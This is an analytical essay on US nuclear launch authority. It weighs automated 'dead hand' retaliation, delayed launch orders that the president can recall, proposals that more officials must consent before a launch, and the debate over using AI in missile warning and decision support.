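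Nearly all specialists reject taking people out of the decision, even those who want AI elsewhere in nuclear command. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could strengthen nuclear stability, insist that accountable humans must make the moral judgement to use the weapons. Others doubt that anyone could build a reliable system that decides without people, because it would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from and its builders might pass on their own assumptions. Soviet analysts gave VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike, selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. Its results contributed to a war scare in 1983.

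Speed is another concern. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch. Hackers might also interfere. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games with officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack.

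*A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) lists rapid retargeting and rockets that transmit launch codes to silos among the functions already automated, and notes that some forms of automation have played a part in near-accidents. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would go further by automating the response. If the purpose is only to make sure that someone can retaliate after the president's death, commanders with advance permission could do that too. The machine has a clear advantage over them only if it can act before the warheads land, and then the decision to retaliate depends on the warning sensors being right.

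### Are automated threats more believable?

A dead hand deters only if the enemy believes in it. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related question, whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer will carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Participants first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on his forces, then a version of an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In the human version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch when Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

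The first experiment used 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 400 for each explicit threat. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent did. Automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points compared with the human version. It also raised the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 10.9 to 20 per cent, and added over 13 points to the estimated chance that Russia would use a weapon by mistake.

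That version of the threat emphasised that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment, on about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that sentence out. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read all three versions.

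| Average answer from members of Parliament | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, human decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the politicians' estimates of deliberate or mistaken use, but it made them slightly more cautious, by 0.18 points on the scale. When Schwartz and Horowitz counted only whether the politicians supported crossing the line, the difference was about nine percentage points. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

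The experiments offer modest support for an American dead hand. They concern a threat made to protect a conquest, whereas a dead hand would threaten retaliation for a nuclear attack, a threat that is already much easier to believe. The participants also learned that Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, and a real enemy might not be sure of that. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building a dead hand, and they worry that other governments will see the same advantage and be tempted to automate their threats.

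### Errors by people and machines with less information

The main objection to all these schemes is that they give the decision to someone, or something, that knows less than the leader would. James Lay, then executive secretary of the National Security Council, raised a version of this objection in 1958 in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The draft instructions let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union or its allies. Lay asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, it might belong to a country there. He also noted that the draft would count a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an attack.

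Losing contact with the capital is weak evidence of war. The links between Washington and the Pacific commander's headquarters in Hawaii reportedly failed for part of every day. The commander, Admiral Harry Felt, passed his authority to officers one level below him, who had similar outages. Eisenhower had wanted to prevent this further delegation. In 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, was out of touch with Moscow while American ships harassed him. A machine could also wrongly infer an attack, and RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

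The objection is weaker when the scheme waits for nuclear explosions. A satellite can mistake sunlight for a rocket, but a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, raises the air pressure and releases radiation. Also requiring a loss of contact makes an error even less likely. If each condition had, say, a one in a thousand chance of being met falsely during a crisis, and the two were independent, both would be met falsely in one crisis in a million.

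They are not fully independent, however, because one accidental explosion near the capital could set off the sensors and cut the communication lines together. Both readings would then be correct even though no enemy had attacked. Seismic and radiation sensors cannot show who caused an explosion or whether it was deliberate, and by then the leaders who might have found out could be dead. Eisenhower's instructions allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible", but a commander cut off from Washington might not be able to identify that enemy.

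In that situation, it matters whether he is permitted or ordered to retaliate. If he is only permitted to, he can wait for better information, and a submarine commander may have plenty of time to look for it. The American orders before October 1968 apparently allowed much less delay, and North Korea's law, read literally, allows none.

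## The case for an order that takes effect hours later

A president who fears dying before he can order retaliation could give the order while the missiles are in flight but have it take effect a few hours later, rather than leave the decision to a commander or a machine. Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed this in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) and called it "decide under attack". Submarines, bombers that had taken off immediately and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out the response. The president would cancel the order before anything launched if the warning turned out to be false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed him.

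Winnefeld would keep immediate launch for a president who was certain of the attack. He proposes the delayed order for a president who is unsure, and having watched many exercises, he thinks most presidents would be. His proposal responds to a much older complaint about launch under attack. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive, accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but argued that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to".

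### The four cases

Winnefeld sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate launch.

| Case | Outcome today | Outcome if the president gives a delayed order instead |
|---|---|---|
| False warning, no immediate launch | A close call | Still a close call, but the president has an order to cancel |
| False warning, immediate launch | A nuclear war started by mistake | The president cancels the order |
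| Real attack, no immediate launch | Perhaps no response, if the attack kills the president or destroys the command system | The response begins hours later, even if he is dead |
| Real attack, immediate launch | Retaliation that nobody can change | Later retaliation, without the silo missiles lost in the meantime, which he can change if he and the command system survive |

Winnefeld expects the option to improve all four outcomes. The benefit is clearest in the two he calls disasters, a launch on a false warning and a failure to respond to a real attack.

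When the attack is real and the president would have launched at once, a delay means losing some silo missiles but gives him time to correct a bad choice. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes an exercise in which President Jimmy Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack, which all but guaranteed an all-out Soviet response. Blair heard this from a retired general who had stood next to Carter. A president whose order took effect hours later could have scaled it down once he was calmer and knew more about the damage.

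The improvement is doubtful when the warning is false and the president would otherwise have waited, because today he would have no order to recall. If a delayed order seems a safe compromise, presidents may give one when they would otherwise have done nothing, and avoiding a mistaken launch then depends on a successful recall. Suppose that 5 presidents in 100 would launch at once on a convincing false alarm, and that the new option cut this to 1, with the other 4 giving delayed orders, but also led 40 who would have waited to give one. The recall would have to fail for more than 4 of these 44 delayed orders, or one in eleven, before the option caused more mistaken launches than it prevented. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the option could be worth having even if the recall were imperfect.

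### How much time the president gains

The president still has to give the delayed order before the warheads arrive. In Blair's sequence, he must decide on an immediate launch by about minute 17. A delayed order only has to reach the crews before the first warheads land at minute 27, and sending it takes about three minutes. By this rough estimate, the president could wait until minute 24, which would double his decision time from seven minutes to fourteen. For a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, he would have about two minutes instead of none by the same estimate.

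A delayed order would also lower the stakes of the decision, because the leader could cancel the order if it was a mistake. But the delay does not help if an attack comes without warning, as might happen with the stealthy cruise missiles that worry Blair.

### False data and machine learning

Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, apply Winnefeld's idea to cyberattacks and to warning software that uses machine learning. They imagine a sergeant at a Space Force base in 2028 whose new system reports an incoming missile but no longer lets him see the raw data. He has less than two minutes to evaluate and report the warning, and he cannot tell whether the software has made a mistake or been hacked.

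Hackers could feed false data into a warning system, which is called spoofing. A major nuclear power might do this to hide real missiles and leave Washington less time to respond. A weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to fake a missile attack, perhaps to start a war between two other countries.

Machine learning adds sources of error even without an attacker. Missile launches are rare, so developers have to train the software partly on simulations, which rely on possibly faulty intelligence about enemy weapons. Software trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. The software may also give operators only a verdict of attack or no attack, whereas they once judged the radar data themselves. Since real attacks almost never happen, it will correctly report "no attack" day after day, and operators may come to trust it too much.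 This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

With a delayed order, nobody has to work out the cause of a false warning in time. Half an hour after the supposed launch, it will be clear whether warheads have landed. Falcone and colleagues want the response to wait for evidence such as confirmed impacts or agreement from more sensors. They also think the delay would discourage an enemy from combining a real strike with a cyberattack that made the warning look doubtful. The enemy would hope that an unsure president would do nothing, but the president could now order a response despite the doubt. Delay helps much less against hidden missiles, because the president has no reason to give an order until he learns of them.

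Falcone and colleagues would let the president choose which forces to prepare. He might ready the submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground. That would make a false alarm less likely to escalate, but it would also leave the bombers easy targets. If he became more confident that the attack was real, and worried that the other forces might not survive, he could send the bombers up as well.

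They also go further than Winnefeld, who only wants to add an option. They want "decide under attack" to become the American posture, and the president in their story has abandoned "launch under attack."

### Why this is not de-alerting

Under Winnefeld's proposal, a launch order would take effect hours after it is given, but the missiles would stay ready to fire. De-alerting instead makes the missiles slow to launch, so a president could not fire them at once even if certain of an attack.

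*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), which the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote at the request of Congress, gives two main reasons for rejecting de-alerting. One is the race to make weapons ready again, which Ford also described. The other is that crews who no longer had to be ready every day would train with less urgency and become less skilled, and might then make mistakes when the weapons went back on alert in a crisis. Neither objection has much force against a delayed order, because the crews would keep their present duties and neither side would have to reassemble anything.

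Abolishing launch under attack is a different proposal, because a government could do it by policy without changing the missiles. Blair wants the United States to stop planning, training and exercising for launch on warning, and then to de-alert or scrap the silo missiles. He would use the minutes after a warning to evacuate the president, successors and senior advisers, who could then take days or weeks to choose a response. The command system would have to last as long as the submarines, and Blair put the cost at perhaps $8 billion a year or more, up from $4 billion.

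Winnefeld's delayed order depends less on such a system than Blair's plan does, because it goes out before the attack can damage the links. A response is therefore more assured if the command system fails. But the order commits the president to a response before he knows what the enemy has done, and he can correct it only if some links survive. Blair's plan allows a better-informed decision if the command system works.

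Montoya and Kemp, in *Launch Under Attack*, also recommend eliminating the option to launch silo missiles early, and argue that the United States would answer a genuine attack even without that option. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply in War on the Rocks, defends the option as a way to protect the force and deter a first strike. Winnefeld avoids most of this dispute by leaving immediate launch available, but this also leaves in place the procedures that, in Blair's view, push presidents towards a premature launch.

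Governments have also tried to delay the start of wars by law. In 1913 and 1914 William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state, signed about thirty treaties under which each side would refer disputes to a commission and not fight until it had reported, normally within a year. Germany never signed one, so none applied when the United States went to war with it in 1917. Governments hardly ever used the treaties. The best-known case was in 1992, when a commission under the treaty with Chile set compensation for a political murder in Washington. The League of Nations Covenant required members to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and then to wait three months after the decision before going to war. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 without waiting. The Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, but the economic sanctions that followed did not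 stop the conquest. These rules failed when a government preferred to fight at once and nobody could make it wait. A delayed nuclear order avoids that problem because the president imposes the delay on his own forces.

### Could the recall fail?

Missile crews now launch only if they receive a valid order, so a broken link prevents a launch. For a delayed response to survive the destruction of the command system, the crews must already hold the order and carry it out at the set time unless they receive a cancellation. A broken link would then no longer prevent a launch. Launch orders already include a launch time, so the basic message might need little change. But the crews would hold working unlock codes for several hours during what might be a false alarm.

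Winnefeld accepts that the recall could fail, but considers this extremely unlikely. A mistaken launch would require a false warning and a presidential order, followed by either the loss of the entire command system in peacetime or the president's incapacitation with no successor available. He reasons that if the warning is false, no warheads will arrive to damage the communication links, so they should still be working when the president wants to cancel.

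Even if the rest of the system worked, a single submarine that missed the cancellation could launch its missiles. If ten submarines held the order and each had a one in a thousand chance of missing every cancellation message, the chance that at least one missed them all would be about one in a hundred. Repeating the message over several independent links would reduce the risk, but people can also send the wrong message. Blair knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

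Winnefeld's assumption of peacetime is more doubtful. Chambers and colleagues expect that a president considering nuclear strikes would probably be well into a conventional war. By then the enemy might already be attacking American satellites, computer networks and other communication links. The same war could therefore cause both a false warning and a communications failure, so the two would no longer be unrelated accidents.

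Falcone and colleagues admit that someone could put convincing false signals into several warning systems, provoke the order and then cut communications. They answer that the delay would give officials time to find other ways to reach the crews, and that no nuclear explosions would have damaged those links. This is a good answer for an attack by a terrorist group, which would have to silence a large military network for hours. It is weaker for an attack by a major power, though such a power would have little reason to provoke a strike on itself. The greater danger is probably that a major power cuts the links for ordinary military reasons and an unrelated false alarm follows.

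Requiring the crews to have evidence of a nuclear explosion before launching would greatly reduce this risk. The confirmation that Falcone and colleagues mention could be that evidence, but they do not explain how it would reach crews who had lost contact. If it came through the command system, a real attack might stop it from arriving and so block the response. If the crews had to judge for themselves, they would be making the kind of decision that pre-delegation gives to commanders.

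### Is it pre-delegation under another name?

A delayed order delegates less than Eisenhower's instructions did in one respect. His commanders had to judge whether an attack met the conditions and how to answer it. Under a delayed order, the president has already chosen the response to a particular warning, and the order ends when he cancels it or the crews carry it out. Winnefeld also insists that the decision would not be automatic, unlike Russia's "Dead Hand".

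That is true while the president or a successor can reach the forces. If nobody can, the crews have an order to launch, whereas Eisenhower's commanders had only permission and could wait for better information. Even Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion before it passed on the authority to launch, and Winnefeld includes no such condition. He also does not address whether surviving commanders could cancel the order. Allowing them to cancel it, though not to give one, would make it less rigid.

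But a president who waits without giving an order may face pressure to delegate anyway. Blair writes that President Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, quietly withdrew pre-delegation around 1993, and that Perry confirmed this to him. Blair expects that if a president chose to ride out an attack, someone on the emergency call would almost certainly ask whether to delegate. The president could then give a delayed order instead of letting a general choose whom to attack.

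### Objections and official policy

Winnefeld anticipated the objection that bombers already offer a delayed response, since their pilots can turn back. He replied that bombers make up a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive or stay in contact. Others might ask why the country needs silo missiles if it will respond after an attack has destroyed most of them. He would keep the missiles for immediate launch and as a backup in case the other weapons had a technical fault.

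The study for Congress appeared three months before his article. The House had wanted it to examine a smaller role for launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate turned it into a broader study of presidential decision time. Chambers and colleagues recommended better-prepared advisers, more durable command links and earlier intelligence about enemy preparations. Their options did not include a delayed order that the president could recall. They wanted to keep prompt launch because its speed and unpredictability would make Russia less confident that it could control a nuclear war. This argument counts against the version by Falcone and colleagues more than against Winnefeld's, in which Russia still could not rule out an immediate response.

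Official policy has also kept the option of prompt launch. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, argued that keeping some forces on alert with that option "maximizes decision time". This makes sense for a president who intends to launch before impact, since missiles that can launch quickly let him decide later, but it does not help one who would rather wait and fears being dead or cut off by the time he is sure. The Biden administration kept the option without relying on it, and in March 2026 Colby called the 2018 review sufficient. Winnefeld's version would fit within that policy, because the missiles would stay on alert and the president could still launch them at once.

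## The case for requiring more people to consent

A delayed order gives the president time to reconsider, but the choice is still his alone. Critics of sole authority think no single person should be able to start a nuclear war, and they want at least one other person to be able to stop the order. They disagree about who that should be. Some would rely on the officers who handle the order, others on cabinet members, congressional leaders or a vote of Congress. Another proposal would have officials approve the possible strikes in peacetime.

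In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair explains that early planners of the American system feared the military might use nuclear weapons without civilian permission. So they concentrated on civilian control and assumed that the civilian at the top would be sane.

### The two-person rule and coded locks

Launching a missile already takes several people. Under the two-person rule, at each stage below the president, two officers must independently check an order and agree that it is valid. In an underground launch post for Minuteman missiles, they compare a code in the message with one in a sealed envelope. If the codes match, they must launch. The missiles also have coded locks, and the unlock codes arrive with the order, so two officers trying to start a war on their own would not have the codes.

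These safeguards only check that an order is authentic. The crew can tell whether the message carries the right codes, but not whether the president was drunk, confused or misinformed when he gave the order. The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who only has to prove his identity.

A valid launch authorization code may not show that an order came from the president. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew, writes that the military has always held these codes and that the president does not have them. During the Cold War, pre-delegation spread them and the unlock codes among many commands, so a crew like his could not have known whether an order came from the president or from an officer acting without permission. Blair writes that the codes stayed with those commands when President Clinton withdrew pre-delegation.

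A second person can object to a launch as well as verify the order. Aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, Vasily Arkhipov reportedly objected to firing its nuclear torpedo. American launch crews verify orders but have no role in deciding whether to launch. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, was removed from the course in 1973 after asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

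### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major with a Distinguished Flying Cross from Vietnam, was training for Minuteman duty at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The Watergate scandal was threatening Richard Nixon's presidency. Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president".

The Air Force took Hering out of training. When he got no satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed to a board of inquiry, where the Air Force argued that an officer carrying out a launch order did not need to know whether it was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and his Air Force career ended in 1975.

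General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had always attached his own conditions to obeying. If so, the Air Force had a practical reason to remove him, because a crew that might refuse makes the deterrent less reliable. Hering denied the claim. He said he would have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience, and had only wanted to know what checks there were on the president's decision. If his account is right, he lost his career because he asked about a check that did not exist.

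Senior officials shared his concern. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to contact him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from Nixon. Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene, and it is unclear what officers would have done if Nixon had given such an order. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) treats such accounts as second-hand but plausible. It also describes a January 2021 call in which the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, told General Milley she feared President Trump might act recklessly before leaving office.

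Improvised arrangements like these can also make war more likely. Blair recounts that in 1973 Kissinger, Schlesinger and two colleagues put American forces on their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis while Nixon slept, and that his own crew took out its launch keys and waited.

### An officer's duty to refuse

Officers must refuse unlawful orders, so in theory everyone who handles a launch order can withhold consent. But a launch crew has almost no basis for judging whether an order is lawful, because the coded message does not include the president's reasons. By Blair's account, crews rehearse launches hundreds of times and can carry one out within a minute or two. Blair's launch post also had four backups in its squadron, so one crew's refusal would probably not have stopped the missiles.

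Senior officers would know more than the crews, but the National Military Command Center sends the order to the crews and the other command posts at the same time, so the head of Strategic Command might have only a few minutes to intervene. Blair thinks an unjustified order would be most likely to be carried out if the president chose an existing plan against a recognised adversary such as Russia, China or North Korea. Officers would have more reason to question a sudden order against a country for which no plan existed, and drawing up a new plan would take time.

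In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had blocked President Trump from using the nuclear codes during the war with Iran. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026), the White House called the claim false and nobody has independently verified it.

### Certification by cabinet members

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman describe two opposite dangers. A president might order a first strike without proper advice and the military might comply, or officers might disobey an order they considered irrational, which would damage civilian control even if the refusal succeeded. Betts and Waxman also mention a less likely danger, that a hacker or a disturbed military aide could send a false order.

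One plan would require two certifications before a first strike. The defence secretary or a designee would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would confirm that it was legal. Officers would have firm legal grounds to refuse an order that lacked either certification. The plan is also meant to protect the president's ability to use the weapons, because officers would have less reason to doubt an order that had both.

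Neither official would have to certify that the strike was wise. The president can also dismiss both of them, and because designees could certify in their place, he would have more people to ask. He would still have to persuade a lawyer that the attack was legal, and finding a more willing one would take time that others could use to object.

Representative Scott Peters proposed a weaker form of certification in the US Congress with *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*. The defence secretary alone would certify to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders would have no vote. The certificate would have to reach them within the seven days before the strike, but the bill sets no minimum notice, so it could arrive just before it.

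### Consent by elected officials or Congress

The scientists Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would instead require agreement from the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* gives three reasons for choosing these officials: both have won elections, the law already designates them as possible commanders in chief, and the president cannot fire them for refusing.

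Others want Congress to decide. Senator Fulbright tried in 1972 to prohibit nuclear use without a declaration of war, notes Whitlark (2019), who urges caution about legislating in this area. Senator Edward Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would forbid spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The separate authorisation matters because, as Blair told the Princeton magazine, a declared war can last for years before a president makes a foolish decision. The Peters bill, by contrast, no longer requires its certificate once Congress has declared war.

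Both bills were still in committee in June 2026, according to the tracking pages *S. 192 (119th) Congressional Activities* and *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview*, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. Six senators, none of them Republican, joined Markey in introducing his bill. He also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

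The war with Iran has made the issue more urgent for campaigners. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) called for both groups to act as a check. In October more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (*200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, Common Dreams, 2026).

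### Blair's new chain of command

Blair would change who receives the order as well as who approves it. As he paraphrases the statute, it places the defence secretary in the chain of command "unless the president directs otherwise". He thinks this loophole explains why the launch procedure can bypass the secretary. He would route a first-use order through the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of STRATCOM, together with their deputies and command posts, so that they could intercept an illegitimate order before it reached anyone able to launch.

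If the United States keeps the option of first use, Blair would also require consent in two stages:

- A group of about ten legislators would vote on the strike. It would include the Speaker, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the leaders of both parties on four defence and intelligence committees. In an emergency, the Speaker and the president pro tempore could act for the group, and they would automatically join the president's emergency call.
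- The defence secretary would then have to agree that the strike served national security, and the attorney general that it was legal.

This is stricter than Betts and Waxman's plan because both the legislators and the defence secretary would judge the decision itself. Blair suggests that Congress could use its control of spending to force the change.

*The President and Nuclear Weapons*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, contains a proposal to obtain consent in peacetime. Lawyers and policy officials from several departments would review every pre-planned nuclear option, and the defence secretary would have to approve it. This adds no delay in a crisis and can cover retaliation too. But the reviewers can only remove bad options from the list, because they cannot know whether a future warning will be real.

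### Why most plans miss false alarms

| Who must act | What they would decide | Does the plan cover launch on warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary and attorney general (Betts and Waxman) | Whether the order is genuine and legal | No |
| Defence secretary (Peters bill) | Whether the decision is valid and legal | No |
| Congress (Markey bill) | Whether to declare war and authorise the strike | Apparently |
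| Legislators, then two cabinet members (Blair) | Whether the strike is justified and legal | No, but he would abolish launch on warning |
| Vice president and Speaker (the three scientists) | Whether to agree with the president | Yes, if officers can reach them |

Most of these plans exempt retaliation because a president who believes missiles are coming has only minutes to decide. But a president responding to a false alarm also believes he is retaliating. Betts and Waxman, for example, would waive the certificates they propose "under conditions of enemy attack", which would appear to exist during a false alarm.

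The Peters bill makes the exemption explicit by requiring no certificate once early-warning systems have detected a missile that would hit the United States or an ally. The bill does not require the missile to be nuclear, or the American strike to be aimed at the country that fired it. An Iranian missile with a conventional warhead, heading for Turkey, would apparently be enough to trigger the exemption.

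The Markey bill may restrict launch on warning as well as first use. It treats any American nuclear attack as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has taken place. If "nuclear strike" means an explosion, launch on warning would need a declaration of war. Congress could not pass one in half an hour, so the bill would in effect ban launch on warning. If missiles in flight could count as a strike, a convincing false alarm could still lead to a launch, but only if both officials confirmed the strike. Either could then prevent the launch by withholding confirmation, which neither can do today.

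The three scientists' proposal deliberately covers every use of nuclear weapons, including a response to a warning. Blair considers their case well argued but doubts that requiring more people to consent would help during launch on warning. The vice president and the Speaker would hear the same hurried briefing as the president, based on the same sensors, and would have no more time. One of them might be more sceptical, but neither would have better information. Blair would remove the time limit by abolishing launch on warning, and he considers checks on the president less important once an attack has happened.

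### Lost time, deadlock and the Constitution

For a first strike, delay is rarely a serious objection, and supporters of these plans see some delay as a benefit. For retaliation, the three scientists reply that the government already claims it could quickly transfer launch authority if the president died, so it should be able to reach a few more people for their consent. This answers only part of the objection, because a transfer of power needs one available successor, whereas their plan needs two particular people to answer the phone and agree.

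The people whose consent the president needs might also disagree, especially if one of them is a Speaker from the other party. Each added veto makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it also makes it more likely that a response to a real attack will be blocked. Advocates of requiring consent would accept deadlock over whether to start a nuclear war, because nobody would launch. Deadlock after a real attack is more dangerous, and an enemy might try to cause it by killing or cutting off someone who must consent.

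Under the scientists' proposal, the president could still order a launch alone if the NMCC could not reach the others whose consent was required. An officer there would have to decide how long to keep trying while missiles were apparently in flight. If he gave up after a minute, the requirement would offer very little protection, but trying for five minutes might use up most of the president's time to decide.

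The constitutional dispute is harder to settle. The Office of Rep. Scott Peters argues that Congress can act because the Constitution does not define the commander in chief's powers. Waxman told Blair that strong arguments support allowing Congress to restrict first use, but that the Justice Department would probably disagree. No close precedent exists, and American courts generally leave such questions to the president and Congress. A president could also sign such a law while reserving a right to disregard it, as George W. Bush did with limits on interrogation in 2005. Betts and Waxman hope to avoid part of this dispute by having the attorney general judge each order, so Congress need not define in advance when a president may act alone.

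The war with Iran has shown that a vote in Congress may achieve little. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, for a resolution directing President Trump to end hostilities. It was the first such measure on Iran to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). NIAC Action, an advocacy group opposed to the war, complains in its statement *Congress Must Sue Trump to End Illegal Iran War* that he ignored it.

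A law restricting first use would be binding, but Congress would still depend on others to obey it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* notes that Congress can answer a disobedient administration only with its control of money, its oversight powers or impeachment. All of these take far longer than a missile launch, and the weapons are already in place. The law could stop a first strike only if officers treated the order as illegal and refused to carry it out. They would have clearer grounds than Hering had, but someone would still have to tell them that the required consent was missing.

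## The dispute over AI in warning and decision support

Requiring more people to consent to a military response does little against a false alarm, because they all hear the same hurried briefing, based on the same sensor data. Supporters of artificial intelligence (AI) hope it will improve the briefing by catching errors sooner and leaving the president more of the available time to decide. Critics expect AI to introduce new errors that nobody has time to find and to make rival states feel they must act faster.

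The two sides are often talking about different tasks for AI, which could filter the data from one sensor, combine data from many sources, judge what an enemy intends, or recommend a response. A filtering error may put one false track on an operator's screen, where someone can still dismiss it, but an error in a recommendation could reach a president who has seven minutes to choose.

### What is in use and what is planned

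American software already does part of the filtering by classifying signals and raising an alert above a preset threshold. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the present systems semi-automated because human operators still interpret the data and assess the threat. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, would take over more of that work. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In November 2026 Agahi still described the benefits as conditional on the software working.

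Software also combines data from different sensors. US Space Command now runs the sensors and the system that fuses their data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system, according to the Senate committee's questions to Correll. He wants to add data from "non-traditional" sensors and expects this to make warnings more accurate.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a more ambitious AI tool to identify space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the tool would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The DIU wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. It complained that existing tools struggle to distinguish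 objects that are close together. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that companies had until 24 September to reply and that a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

The tool is only planned, and its connection to nuclear warning is uncertain. Military Times discusses it mainly as help for missile defence crews, who are short of interceptors, while Agahi treats it as an example of what AI could do for nuclear warning. A tool that worked well in missile defence could easily spread to nuclear warning.

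The DIU wants the alerts to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated" operation. As these terms are usually used, an analyst in the loop must act before an alert goes further, and so would still be able to hold back an odd reading. A human on the loop supervises and can step in, but might have only seconds to do so. An automated system sends its output straight to other machines, so an operator would no longer be able to hold back a reading.

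Much less is public about software that judges intent. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues, from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which try to predict an enemy launch and prevent it, for example by disabling the weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, claimed that AI can help troops understand the tactics an adversary might use (Department of Defense's *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting*), but he was not discussing nuclear weapons. Neither source shows that NORAD or the president now receives an AI assessment of whether an enemy means to attack.

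AI recommendations are in use in conventional war. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to identify possible targets in Iran in 2026, and that this made targeting much faster. For nuclear weapons, they still seem to be a proposal. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July that some advocates want automation to help commanders, including the president, make nuclear decisions (Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026)).

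| Job | Public evidence in late 2026 | Whose power to delay it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sensor data | Rule-based software in use; machine learning in development by 2024 | Operators at the sensor sites |
| Fusing sources | Sensor fusion in use; AI fusion with intelligence reports planned | Warning teams and NORAD's commander |
| Judging intent | Claims that AI is entering systems that predict launches | NORAD's commander and the president's advisers |
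| Recommending a response | In use for conventional targets; only proposed for nuclear ones | STRATCOM's commander and the president |

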